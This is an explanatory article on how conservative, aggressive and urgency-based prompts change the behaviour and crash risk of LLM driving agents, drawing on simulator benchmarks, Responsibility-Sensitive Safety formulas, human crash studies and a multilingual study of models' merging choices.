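# Conservative and aggressive driving prompts: how style instructions change the safety and behaviour of LLM driving agents

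## Driving styles, language models and where an instruction enters the car

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can drive a car, at least in simulation. *Drive Like a Human* (2023) describes an early attempt in which GPT-3.5 received driving rules and cautions in a prompt and chose a simulated car's moves on a highway. Researchers have since also used LLMs to write the driving rules or to tune the conventional software that drives the car. In each case, a person can add a style instruction, such as "drive conservatively", "drive aggressively" or "get there fast", which can change how much risk the car takes.

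Suppose the ego vehicle (the car under the system's control) is travelling at 30 m/s, about 108 km/h, in the middle lane of a highway. A car 45 metres ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, and the left lane has a usable but not generous gap between two other cars. A conservative driver slows to 25 m/s and waits. An aggressive driver takes the gap, probably accelerating to reach it before it closes. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Hang, Huang et al., 2022) describes human drivers similarly. Aggressive drivers accelerate suddenly and change lanes often, while conservative drivers choose lower speeds and larger gaps and take longer as a result. The conservative prompt given to a model in *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2025) likewise puts keeping speed or slowing down first, changing lanes second, and speeding up or overtaking last.

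Two quantities describe how tight such a situation is. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, here 45 / 30, or 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the same gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, here 45 / 5, or 9 seconds. One can indicate danger when the other does not. A car 10 metres behind another, both travelling at 25 metres per second, has a headway of 0.4 seconds but no time to collision, because the gap is not closing. The safety cost that Hang and colleagues assign to following another car is zero in that case, even though the car is following very closely. There is also no agreed threshold for danger. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving (LLM4AD)*, treat a time to collision above 2 seconds as safe in their simulator benchmark, but use 1.5 seconds for a real car, on the grounds that a human needs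 about that long to take over and brake.

### Where the words act

The term "LLM driving agent" covers quite different systems, including some in which the model chooses every move and others in which the model runs only before the car sets off. This difference determines when a style instruction takes effect, how quickly the car can respond to traffic, and what a person can inspect afterwards.

In the most direct arrangement, the model picks each action. The prompt for every decision contains both the instruction and the current state of the road, so a passenger's new wording takes effect at the next decision. This arrangement is slow. Zeng and colleagues timed DiLu, an LLM driver that looks up similar past situations before it decides, at 12 to 14 seconds per decision. At 30 metres per second, a car covers nearly 400 metres in 13 seconds. *PADriver* (Kou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reduced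 the delay to 1.4 seconds with a small model trained for the job, but a car at that speed still travels 42 metres in that time. The delay may not affect simulated results, since a simulator can pause until the model answers. People can inspect a written record of each choice, and PADriver's output even includes a danger level for every available action. Such a record is useful, though the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced the choice.

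Alternatively, the model writes a program that drives the car on its own. The style instruction affects the program only when the model writes the code or revises it after a crash in testing. The program that Zeng and colleagues obtained this way needs less than a microsecond per decision, and an engineer can read the code before anyone gets in and see, for example, the following distance at which the car slows down. But a passenger who wants a different style needs a different program, and the code can only respond to the situations its conditions cover.

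A third option is to use the LLM to help train another controller (the rules, program or trained network that turns the car's observations into speed and steering). In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher numerical reward, and the LLM can supply part of that reward. *Human-centric Reward Optimization* (2024) reports three agents trained with different prompts. The conservative agent changed lanes and sped up least, and the aggressive one sped up most. The instruction acts only during training, and the finished network is fast (Zeng and colleagues timed one of this general type at 0.2 milliseconds per decision). It is also the hardest of these systems to inspect, because the style is spread over thousands of network weights. One can read the prompt and the rewards, but the practical way to find out what the network learned is to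 watch it drive.

A more modest approach is to have the model set only the planner's parameters, the numbers that fix how conventional driving software drives, such as target speed or the duration of a lane change. In Talk2Drive, the real-car system of Cui and colleagues, a passenger speaks, GPT-4 interprets the request on a remote server, and the car receives a new target speed and settings for how far along the path its steering aims. The new settings take effect some seconds after the passenger speaks and then persist, while the ordinary software keeps reacting to traffic at its own rate. A person or another program can check the few numbers before they reach the car. Talk2Drive rejects badly formed code and commands that make no sense in context, such as a move to the left from the leftmost lane. Code outside the language model that changes or blocks unsafe commands in this way is called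 a safety filter.

Cui and colleagues also sorted their test drivers' requests by directness, which varied widely. "Drive as fast as you can" is a style instruction, while "I'm really in a hurry now" is an urgency cue. An urgency cue gives the model a fact about the rider, and the model has to infer what driving style, if any, should follow from it.

Finally, vision-language-action models take in camera images and text and output a path or control commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into end-to-end designs, where one model reasons and acts, and dual systems, where a slow model guides a fast planner. The instruction can be given to the model directly, alongside the images, or used to retrieve stored examples of driving in the requested style, which the model receives with the current scene. Either way, the instruction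 can take effect mid-drive. An end-to-end model has to finish its reasoning in time to respond to the road, whereas the planner in a dual system can keep reacting while it waits for new guidance. Afterwards, a person can inspect the planned path, any explanation the model wrote and, in a retrieval system, the examples it used. To see how the wording affected the driving, one has to run the same scene again with different wording.

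### What "aggressive" mixes up

If the left lane in the earlier example were empty for 300 metres, overtaking would be faster than waiting and hardly more dangerous. A driver who stays in lane but closes up to 10 metres behind the slow car takes a good deal of risk and gains no time. A driver who cuts in so sharply that the car behind has to brake may be in little danger personally, while others bear most of the consequences. People call all of these "aggressive", so a model told to drive aggressively could reasonably do any of them, and two models could follow the same instruction in very different ways.

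Engineers often merge the meanings on purpose. Hang and colleagues define aggressiveness as a number κ between 0 and 1 and have each car minimise

cost = (1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × efficiency cost,

where the efficiency cost grows with the square of the shortfall from maximum speed. At κ = 0 the car cares only for safety, at κ = 1 only for speed. That is a sensible way to build a controller with one dial. It is no evidence that speed and safety conflict, because the conflict is part of the definition, and consideration for others has no term of its own. Whether a language model told to be aggressive moves along this same line is an empirical matter. The quantity of interest there is its risk preference: how much chance of a crash it accepts for a given gain in time or progress, judged by what it does.

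Risk preference is easy to confuse with lack of skill, since both can lead to crashes. Cui and colleagues describe a program that a model wrote in response to the words "Alright, you can start driving." A stationary vehicle stood 6.8 metres ahead, but the program only checked for stopped vehicles within 5 metres, so it was free to drive off towards the speed limit. The instruction didn't call for haste, and nothing suggests that the faulty rule reflected a preference for risk.

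Running the same system under several instructions, with everything else fixed, helps to separate its skill from its willingness to take risks. If it slows down and leaves longer gaps when told to be careful but still crashes as often, the problem is mostly skill. If it crashes more only when told to hurry, the cause is less clear. It may have accepted risks it had judged correctly, or the higher speed may have exposed misjudgements that slow driving had hidden. Speeds, headways and the gaps in traffic it rejected are better evidence than crash counts, which cannot distinguish these explanations.

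### Two test worlds and their scores

Much of the research on style takes place in highway-env, a free simulator of a straight multi-lane road seen from above. The agent has five actions: keep, faster, slower, left and right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* documentation, these only adjust a target lane or target speed, and built-in controllers steer and accelerate the car. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists defaults of four lanes, 50 other vehicles, 40-second runs and one decision per second, with a reward that rises with speed between 20 and 30 metres per second and a penalty for collision. The "slower" action cannot take the car below a minimum speed, which Zeng and colleagues set at 20 metres per second, warning their model that braking was impossible. At that minimum, even the most cautious driver sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a crash.

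Studies usually report a success rate, the share of runs finished without failure, but they define failure differently. In highway-env, success tends to mean surviving until the time limit, which favours a car that hardly does anything. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested models that were asked to pick "the safest and most reasonable" action at each step. Success rates ran from 72 to 94 per cent, with almost no lane changes and very low speed scores, and the fastest of the four configurations had the lowest success rate. A 94 per cent success rate achieved this way reflects caution much more than the ability to drive in traffic.

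*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source city simulator of the same name that is closer to a real street. It has buildings, vehicles, adjustable weather and configurable sensors, so an agent can drive from camera images. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, 2024) used the simulator to build a benchmark of 220 routes, each about 150 metres long, which together cover 44 kinds of traffic situation.

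Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, meaning the car's actions change what it meets next. In an open-loop test, the system proposes a path for a fixed recorded scene, and a program compares that path with the recorded one. Open-loop tests need few resources, but the other drivers in the recording can't react if the model proposes to squeeze into a gap. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven driving systems and found no significant relation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop performance. The system with the smallest error had the second-worst closed-loop score. Across eight systems, newer open-loop measures that check for collisions and progress predicted closed-loop performance much better.

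The closed-loop score is the Driving Score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90 per cent of a route and runs two red lights gets 90 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44.1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead divides the percentage completed by one plus the sum of the penalties, with 0.4 for each red light, so the same drive scores 50. Inconsiderate driving barely affects the score, apart from a penalty for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. Success rate on Bench2Drive is stricter than in highway-env, because the car must reach its destination in the time allowed and without any violations.

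How a benchmark treats slow driving matters more for comparing styles. Wang and colleagues describe two ways of scoring Bench2Drive. One multiplies the score by 0.7 each time the car is too slow, so a conservative instruction can lower the Driving Score without any collision. The other removes this penalty and relaxes the time limit, and that change alone raised one system's score from 65.89 to 73.86. Speed is then measured separately as Efficiency, which *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as the car's speed relative to nearby traffic, averaged over 20 checkpoints. Wang and colleagues mistakenly blame "too slow" penalties for the weak Driving Score of one very cautious system, but the scores they compare come from the version without those penalties.

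Bench2Drive has other weaknesses that bear on driving style. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that its default controller can replace a model's own steering with steering towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. On a ten-route subset, a car that ignored its sensors and drove at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.57, against 53.42 and 52.37 for two well-known trained systems. When they stopped the controller from overriding the steering, the first system's score fell to 19.76 and the second's hardly changed. Across eight models, the benchmark's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A conservative instruction that only made the car get stuck more often would therefore probably raise its comfort score.

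## Why a request for speed can raise the chance of a crash

In the highway example above, a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 45 metres behind one travelling at 25. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the company Mobileye that turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, into formulas. Under its formula for following distance, the 45-metre gap would already count as dangerous. This formula gives the plainest argument that haste reduces safety, since it depends on little more than speed, reaction time and brakes.

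### Room to stop

Suppose the car in front brakes hard until it stops. From speed v_f and with deceleration b_f, it covers v_f² / (2b_f) metres. The car behind travels on at speed v_r for a reaction time ρ, then brakes with deceleration b_r. It covers v_r ρ metres before braking and v_r² / (2b_r) metres afterwards. To avoid a collision, it needs a starting gap at least as large as the difference between the two stopping distances:

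gap = v_r ρ + v_r² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 metres (its reaction distance plus its braking distance, minus the leader's braking distance), a headway of about 1.6 seconds. A 2-second headway (60 metres) is therefore safe. With a 0.8-second headway (24 metres), the cars collide three seconds after the leader starts braking, when the follower is travelling at 18 m/s and the leader at 6 m/s.

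At 40 m/s the same cars need a gap of about 73 metres, or 1.8 seconds. The required headway grows because braking distance rises with the square of speed. A car that keeps a headway of 1.7 seconds is safe at 30 m/s but unsafe at 40 m/s. A request for speed can therefore remove the safety margin even if the model does not shorten its headway.

The full formula also allows for a follower that accelerates during its reaction time, as a driver trying to reach a gap in traffic might. Accelerating at 2 m/s² raises the required distance at 30 m/s from 49 to 60 metres, which is the entire 2-second headway. In the opening example, where the leader is slower, the follower needs 66 metres even without accelerating, and has 45. If it slows to 25 m/s, it needs only 38. Braking gently at 2 m/s² would shorten the gap by about 6 metres to 39, so the conservative response just about restores a safe distance.

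Reaction time includes the time the software takes to decide. At 30 m/s, PADriver's 1.4 seconds per decision would raise the required distance to 61 metres, and DiLu's 13 seconds would raise it to about 409 metres. This matters only when the language model itself has to order the braking, not when ordinary software keeps monitoring the road. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle, where the safety distance also depends on response time.

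Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower who responds as the rules require will never hit the car in front, provided that car doesn't brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also formally verifies RSS, including this case. Software can enforce the RSS following distance regardless of the prompt. But the formula for that distance assumes a worst case and doesn't give the probability of a crash. A car can follow 0.8 seconds behind another for hours without harm if nobody ahead brakes hard.

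If this argument is right, an aggressive instruction should produce higher speeds or shorter headways, and the extra crashes should mostly be rear-end collisions after sudden braking. In a simulator where the other cars seldom brake hard, headways could shrink a lot before crashes increased.

### How much risk a saved second is worth

Overtaking, merging and crossing a junction can all save time, but each carries some chance of a crash. If the time saved has value B and a crash does harm C, the manoeuvre is worthwhile when its crash probability p satisfies p × C < B, or p < B / C. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as the time saved by one lane change is good. The driver should then accept any lane change with a crash probability below 1 in 10,000. A driver who values time five times as much should accept any below 1 in 2,000, even with the same road, car and driving skill.

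The risk of a crash accumulates over repeated manoeuvres. If each manoeuvre has an independent probability p of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash in n manoeuvres is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over fifty manoeuvres, raising p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 raises that chance from about 0.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

Those figures overstate the effect in most traffic, because the threshold is the highest risk a driver would accept and most lane changes are much safer. A driver in a hurry adds only the lane changes with a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. There are hardly any of these on an open road, where almost every lane change is easy, but there may be many in dense traffic. If this argument is right, conservative and aggressive instructions should produce similar crash rates on empty roads and increasingly different ones as traffic gets denser. An urgency cue should also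 matter, because it is a reason to value time more.

Drivers can follow such a threshold without calculating it. According to the National Academies' *Managing Speed*, some drivers say the trade-off is not foremost in their minds, and others say they are not conscious of making it. Yet few of them drive as fast as their cars can go, even where there is little enforcement, so something else limits their speed.

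In conventional planning software, the threshold can be a number. The planner in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) has a maximum allowable risk. Its designers varied this limit in a test on a weaving section, where vehicles joining and leaving a road cross paths. Raising the limit improved efficiency significantly, while a low limit made the car overly conservative. But the designers built this trade-off into the planner, as Hang and colleagues did with their aggressiveness dial. A language model has no comparable setting that an engineer can read.

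### More manoeuvres, with less margin

A driver in a hurry also changes lanes more often. If the risk per manoeuvre stays at 1 in 10,000, making 150 manoeuvres instead of 50 raises the total risk from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. If the accepted risk per manoeuvre also rises to 1 in 2,000, the total is 7.2 per cent, more than 14 times the starting figure. Neither change is obvious in a single decision, which is one reason reading a model's explanations one at a time may not reveal the danger.

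So far the driver has judged every risk correctly. A real system misjudges distances, speeds and other drivers' intentions, and those mistakes matter most when there is little room to spare. Suppose the follower that needs 48.75 metres estimates the gap with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 metres. If it aims for 60 metres, the true gap will be too short about 1 per cent of the time. If it aims for 50 metres, that happens about 40 per cent of the time, even though its estimates are just as accurate.

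Researchers can separate these two effects by counting lane changes as well as crashes. If haste only adds manoeuvres, crashes per kilometre should rise while crashes per lane change stay level. If haste also brings the driving task closer to the limit of what the model can handle, crashes per lane change should rise too, and more steeply for a weaker model. Crashes per run are harder to interpret, because in a run of fixed duration a car at 30 m/s covers 50% more road than a car at 20 m/s.

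### Evidence from human drivers

Research on people supports the link between speed and crashes much more firmly than the link between short headways and crashes. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) combined studies of roads where the speed limit or its enforcement had changed. They estimated that the number of injury accidents varies with average speed to the power of 3.9, and the number of deaths to the power of 5.5. If average speed rose by 10 per cent, there would be about 45 per cent more injury accidents and 69 per cent more deaths. The estimates rest on fairly few results, 31 for injury accidents and 18 for deaths.

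In *Speed and speeding*, a review for the European Commission, Van den Berghe, van Schagen and colleagues (2025) state that driving 10 km/h faster raises the risk of a fatal crash to 220 per cent of its original level. Their curve draws on the work of Elvik and colleagues, so it is not independent support. The review explains that a faster car covers more ground before its driver reacts, takes longer to stop, and leaves other people less time to get out of the way. Most of this would also apply if a computer were driving. The review also lists being in a hurry among the five main reasons why people speed.

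A style instruction changes the speed of one car, not of all traffic. Elvik and colleagues re-analysed three Australian studies that compared cars involved in crashes with other cars on the same roads. They found that the relationship between speed and crashes had the same shape for individual drivers as for all traffic, but was perhaps slightly weaker. They also accepted a criticism that these studies had not allowed for differences between drivers. People who drive fast may also be reckless in other ways, in which case some of the risk attributed to speed has other causes. Experiments on LLM driving agents can avoid this problem, because the same model can drive the same road under both instructions.

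Studies using cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars also link speeding to crashes. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), which draws on more than 900 crashes, reports that travelling well above the speed limit creates about 13 times the risk. Work Truck, a trade magazine, describes a AAA Foundation analysis of an earlier 100-car study, in which speeding nearly tripled the odds of a crash and aggressive behaviour more than doubled them. The two estimates for speeding may differ partly because of how it was defined. Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, a re-analysis of the larger study, gives the category as "Speeding over limit and too fast for conditions". A person reviewing the video has to judge whether a car was too fast for the conditions, and may be more likely to decide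 that it was after seeing a crash.

Following too closely, on the other hand, was rare or absent in the crashes that Virginia Tech analysed. This doesn't refute the formula, because a close follower crashes only when the car ahead brakes hard, and rarity among crashes doesn't measure risk unless one also knows how common close following is in ordinary driving. Still, the argument about following distance has less support here, even though its mathematics is the cleanest.

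Speed also makes crashes more severe, which a simple crash count doesn't show. Van den Berghe and colleagues cite research in which 90 per cent of pedestrians survive being hit at about 30 km/h and only 20 per cent at about 50 km/h. They also cite an estimate that 38 per cent die at 70 km/h, which is hard to reconcile with 80 per cent dying at 50 km/h. The researchers agree that the risk of death rises with speed but disagree about how steeply. CARLA's penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same at any speed.

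### Two aggressive drivers at once

Whether a risky move ends in a crash depends partly on the other driver. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, studied this with simulated pairs of drivers on a three-lane highway. Each driver chooses a lane by predicting how the others will respond. More aggressive drivers look less far ahead in time and notice later that another car is entering their lane. They ran 100 Monte Carlo simulations with random distances between the cars and scored each with a "collision possibility" index, which is 1 when the cars touch and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The index therefore measures closeness, not the probability of a crash.

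Two aggressive drivers produced the highest scores. When an aggressive driver met a cautious one, the score stayed low if the cars started more than 50 metres apart but rose at shorter distances. The researchers' explanation is that the aggressive driver still changed lanes quickly while the cautious one failed to react. Two cautious drivers gave no meaningful result, and in a separate test of such a pair, neither car changed lanes.

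Yoo and Langari also simulated a stretch of busy highway. Drivers at 75 per cent aggressiveness had 2 crashes and 26 near-crashes, compared with 1 and 12 for attentive drivers. The difference in crashes is too small to be evidence, and the near-crashes are more informative. But the model makes aggressive drivers notice other cars late, so they were very unlikely to come out safer. The simulation is more useful for what it adds about pairs of drivers.

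Hang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three automated cars turning left at a junction without traffic lights. When two of the cars had medium aggressiveness (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the shortest time to collision between them was 3.82 seconds. Raising one car to 0.8 lengthened this to 5.43 seconds, because that car sped up and cleared the junction sooner. When the two cars were set to 0.8 and 0.9, the time fell to 0.80 seconds. One aggressive car among patient ones can therefore look safer than average. An experiment in which all the surrounding traffic gives way should understate the danger of an aggressive instruction, and putting several aggressive agents on the same road should reveal it.

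### When caution is dangerous

The stopping formula also shows that timid driving can be dangerous. When a car joins a highway where traffic moves at 30 m/s, the car behind needs a gap of 49 metres to be safe if the joining car matches that speed, but 80 metres if it joins at 20 m/s. Accelerating firmly on the slip road is therefore both quicker and safer. If a nervous driver brakes hard needlessly, such as for a shadow, a car following 24 metres behind will hit them just as it would if the stop were necessary, even though the follower may be at fault.

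Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worried about excessive caution too. At 30 m/s, a car that assumed the vehicle ahead could stop instantly would need a gap of 105 metres, which they note would rule out a normal flow of traffic. They also reject the idea that a careful car should change lanes only when no other driver has to adjust. In their view, overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks the road.

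It is less certain that driving slowly is safer in itself. American research published in 1964 found a U-shaped curve, with the most crashes among cars much slower or much faster than the rest. *Accidents overtaking and speed control*, a 1971 paper, attributed the curve to overtaking. If cars in the next lane are 50 metres apart and moving at 30 m/s, twelve of them pass a car at 20 m/s each minute, and a car at 40 m/s passes twelve of them each minute, so by this count the slow and fast cars are equally exposed.

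Later work cast doubt on much of the extra risk that the U-shaped curve showed for slow drivers. According to the US Federal Highway Administration, turning vehicles accounted for 44 per cent of the crashes in one early study, and leaving them out greatly weakened the curve. Those vehicles were slow because they were turning rather than because their drivers were timid. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that drivers faster than the average run a higher risk, while slower drivers run neither a higher nor a lower one. The 2006 review *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes* had found the evidence on much slower vehicles inconclusive.

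Slow drivers may still contribute to some crashes. SWOV also reports that roads with larger differences in speed have more crashes, though nobody can reliably say how many more. A slow car may cause a collision between two others that are trying to pass it, and that collision would not appear in the slow car's own record or in most simulator scores.

If excessive caution is dangerous for LLM driving agents, an agent told to drive conservatively should hit things less often, but be hit from behind more often, fail more merges and cause more trouble among the cars around it. A neutral instruction could then lead to the fewest problems overall. If slowness is harmless, the conservative agent should simply arrive late.

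### Speed through skill

A better driver can be faster without being less safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an automated car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the follower at 30 m/s needs a gap of only 17 metres, so the 0.8-second headway that was dangerous before becomes safe. Better prediction also helps. In a test with five cars, Hang and colleagues kept each car's aggressiveness fixed and changed only how the cars chose their moves. When the car nearer the conflict point could anticipate the other's response, the shortest time to collision between two of the cars rose from 2.53 to 3.93 seconds.

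More skilled drivers are not necessarily safer, though. In *Traffic Safety* (2004), Leonard Evans argues that drivers can use extra skill to go faster and overtake more tightly. Elvik and colleagues suggest that safety equipment may make speed matter more. A car with emergency brake assistance might just avoid an accident at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would crash at both speeds.

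Comparing two controllers should therefore give different results from giving one controller two instructions. The faster of two controllers may well crash less because it is the better driver. An instruction to hurry does not make a controller more skilled, so the extra speed should make it somewhat less safe, unless the conservative version was more cautious than safety required, for example by waiting behind a slow car beside an empty lane.

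## What models choose on paper when a rider is in a hurry

If saved time is worth more to a rider in a hurry, a driver acting for that rider should accept riskier manoeuvres. Researchers can test whether a language model does this by describing a traffic situation in words, mentioning why the passenger is travelling, and asking what the car should do. The answers can show whether the model prefers cautious or risky manoeuvres and which details strengthen that preference. Because the test doesn't simulate the manoeuvre the model chooses, it can't measure how often the car would crash.

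Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B in English, Chinese and French on four everyday driving situations: joining a freeway, meeting a vehicle trying to join, following a cyclist, and approaching a pedestrian near a crosswalk. For each situation, they drew 1,500 cases at random from all combinations of conditions such as weather, distance and vehicle type, and divided them among the nine model-language pairs. They presented each case once, and the model picked one of three options and gave a reason.

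The options ran from aggressive through neutral to conservative. When joining the freeway, the car could accelerate and merge even if others had to brake hard, could signal and see whether the other driver gave way, or could slow down and merge behind. The urgency cues in the prompts described the passenger as in no hurry, late for work, or trying to reach a hospital. None of the prompts specified a driving style, so the study tests what models infer from a passenger's urgency rather than how they respond to an instruction like "drive aggressively".

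In the 1,500 merging cases, the models chose the aggressive option 403 times, the neutral one 476 times and the conservative one 621 times.

### How much a hurry counts

To find out what drove these choices, Bao and colleagues fitted an ordered logit model. This statistical method assumes that every case has a hidden caution score, which is a weighted sum of its features plus some random variation. Two cut-off points divide the scale. A case below the lower one gets the aggressive option, a case above the upper one gets the conservative option, and a case in between gets the neutral one. Fitting the model means finding the weights and cut-offs that best reproduce the actual choices. For merging, the result is

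probability of merging forcefully = 1 / (1 + e^(s + 2.195)),

where s is the weighted sum. It is 0 for a case that is average in every respect, and falls by 1.982 for each standard deviation of extra urgency. If the three levels of urgency came up equally often, as random sampling should roughly ensure, one level is about 1.22 standard deviations. For an otherwise average case, the equation then gives a 1 per cent chance of a forceful merge with no hurry, 10 per cent for a passenger who is late for work, and 56 per cent for one who needs a hospital.

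Averaged over all the cases, urgency has a smaller effect, because rain or the choice of model often already determined the choice. Bao and colleagues report that one standard deviation of urgency adds 0.189 to the probability of the aggressive option. On the same basis, rain adds 0.311 to the probability of the conservative option, and using GPT-4o instead of the other two models adds 0.276. These figures are hard to compare directly because they concern different options. On the caution scale, the developer's choice of model mattered about as much as a medical emergency. Switching to GPT-4o from one of the other models raises the score by about 5.3 points, while going from no hurry to a medical emergency lowers it by about 4.9. Going from sun to rain raises it by about 5.6.

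A bolder merge on the way to hospital isn't clearly a mistake, and many passengers would want one. Being late for work is a weaker reason for one, but the published analysis can't isolate its effect because it codes urgency as 0, 1 or 2 and treats both steps as equally large. The 10 per cent figure above depends on that assumption, and medical emergencies could account for most of the effect.

The facts that should decide whether a merge is safe had much less influence than urgency. The space ahead of the conflict point ranged from 20 to 300 metres, yet its weight was less than a quarter of urgency's. The weight on which car would arrive first was about a twelfth of urgency's. The other car's speed and distance enter the final equation only through those arrival times. Rain counted more than three times as much as a slippery road surface, although rain can also reduce visibility. In the threshold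 p < B / C, the models readily raised B, the value of saving time, but seem to have given little weight to p, the chance of a crash. A human driver in a hurry might accept a smaller gap, but would still care a great deal about its size.

The ordered logit model also assumes that a feature shifts the score equally at both cut-offs, but a statistical test rejected this assumption. When Bao and colleagues refitted the equations without it, every effect kept the same direction and significance. These results are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

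### Cyclists and pedestrians

The models were more cautious when their car was on the freeway and another driver wanted to merge. They chose not to yield in 214 cases, to hold their speed but be ready to back off in 343, and to make room in 943. Behind a cyclist, they chose to honk lightly and overtake in 163 cases, to edge closer in 210, and to stay back in 1,127.

The weight on urgency hardly differed between these situations, at 1.98 for merging, 2.03 for yielding and 1.90 for the cyclist. The starting points did differ, and most of the cyclist cases began so far towards the cautious end that urgency didn't move them past a cut-off. The labels also cover unequal dangers. Overtaking a cyclist with 300 metres of clear road ahead and forcing a line of fast traffic to brake both count as aggressive here.

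According to Bao and colleagues, Llama stayed behind the cyclist every time, although it was one of the bolder models in the merging cases. It was more cautious than GPT-4o here, and most of the bold choices must have come from DeepSeek. The study's equation makes GPT-4o look like the cautious model here too, because it compares GPT-4o with DeepSeek and Llama combined.

Near the crosswalk, neither urgency nor anything else in the description made much difference to the models' choices. GPT-4o and Llama always chose the neutral option, which was to slow down but keep moving while watching the pedestrian. DeepSeek chose it 1,428 times, with 17 aggressive and 55 conservative choices. (Those counts add up to 1,500, which should have been the total for all three models combined, so either the counts or the description of the method is wrong.) The models hardly ever chose to slow right down or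 stop to let the person cross, even though the cases included children and people walking towards the crosswalk. Bao and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as a shared concern for pedestrians.

### Which model, and in which language

Models merged more boldly when prompted in Chinese or French than in English. Switching from English to Chinese had about half the effect of raising the urgency by one step, and switching to French had nearly two thirds. Models were also more cautious with the cyclist when the prompt was in English.

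The yielding results are less clear because the paper's text and results table disagree. According to the text, Chinese prompts raise the probability of the conservative option by 0.075 compared with French ones, but in the table Chinese has a weight of −1.756, which would make it much more aggressive than French. A missing minus sign alone would not explain the discrepancy, since an effect of 0.075 would correspond to a weight of roughly 0.75. Until someone reruns the analysis, the finding that French prompts produce the most aggressive driving rests mainly on the merging cases.

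Bao and colleagues checked their translations and found no sign that the Chinese or French wording was more forceful. They suggest that developers do most of their safety training in English, that the models split text differently in each language, or that French writing about driving reflects more assertive habits. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The first is less convincing because *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports bolder behaviour in English than in Japanese. In its simulated crisis, Claude Sonnet launched a strike in 93 per cent of runs when both the prompt and the reasoning were in English, and in 7 per cent when both were in Japanese. With an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, the figure was 37 per cent, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. A multilingual car's behaviour might therefore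 depend on whether its software translates a passenger's words before the model reasons.

Newer models may be more consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to political votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes, compared with 58.3 per cent for a Llama model. Political questions are very different from merging, but this result is a reason not to assume that current models show the language effects that Bao and colleagues found in models from 2024 and early 2025.

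Differences between models seem more durable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without assigning them a personality. The models steered a simulated drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. They also rated the danger from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare decisions made at the same level of perceived danger. This helps distinguish a model that accepts risk from one that fails to detect it.

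Five of the six models kept almost the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, taking the most risk with the drone and the least in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task, which is the closest of the three to driving, did not agree significantly with the order in either of the others. Llama's behaviour also changed between merging and following a cyclist. A model's general reputation for caution is therefore some guide to how it will drive, but not a reliable one without testing in the situation in question.

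### When a model treats a hurry as an order

Some systems turn a sign that the rider is in a hurry directly into a driving style. In an example from *Drive As You Like* (2025), the user says "I am running late for work" and the language model selects the planner's aggressive strategy, which makes the car accelerate earlier and travel faster. The user didn't ask for aggressive driving and might have wanted a better route instead. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a more cautious system that uses a model to score how aggressively a command asks the car to drive and refuses commands it judges unsafe.

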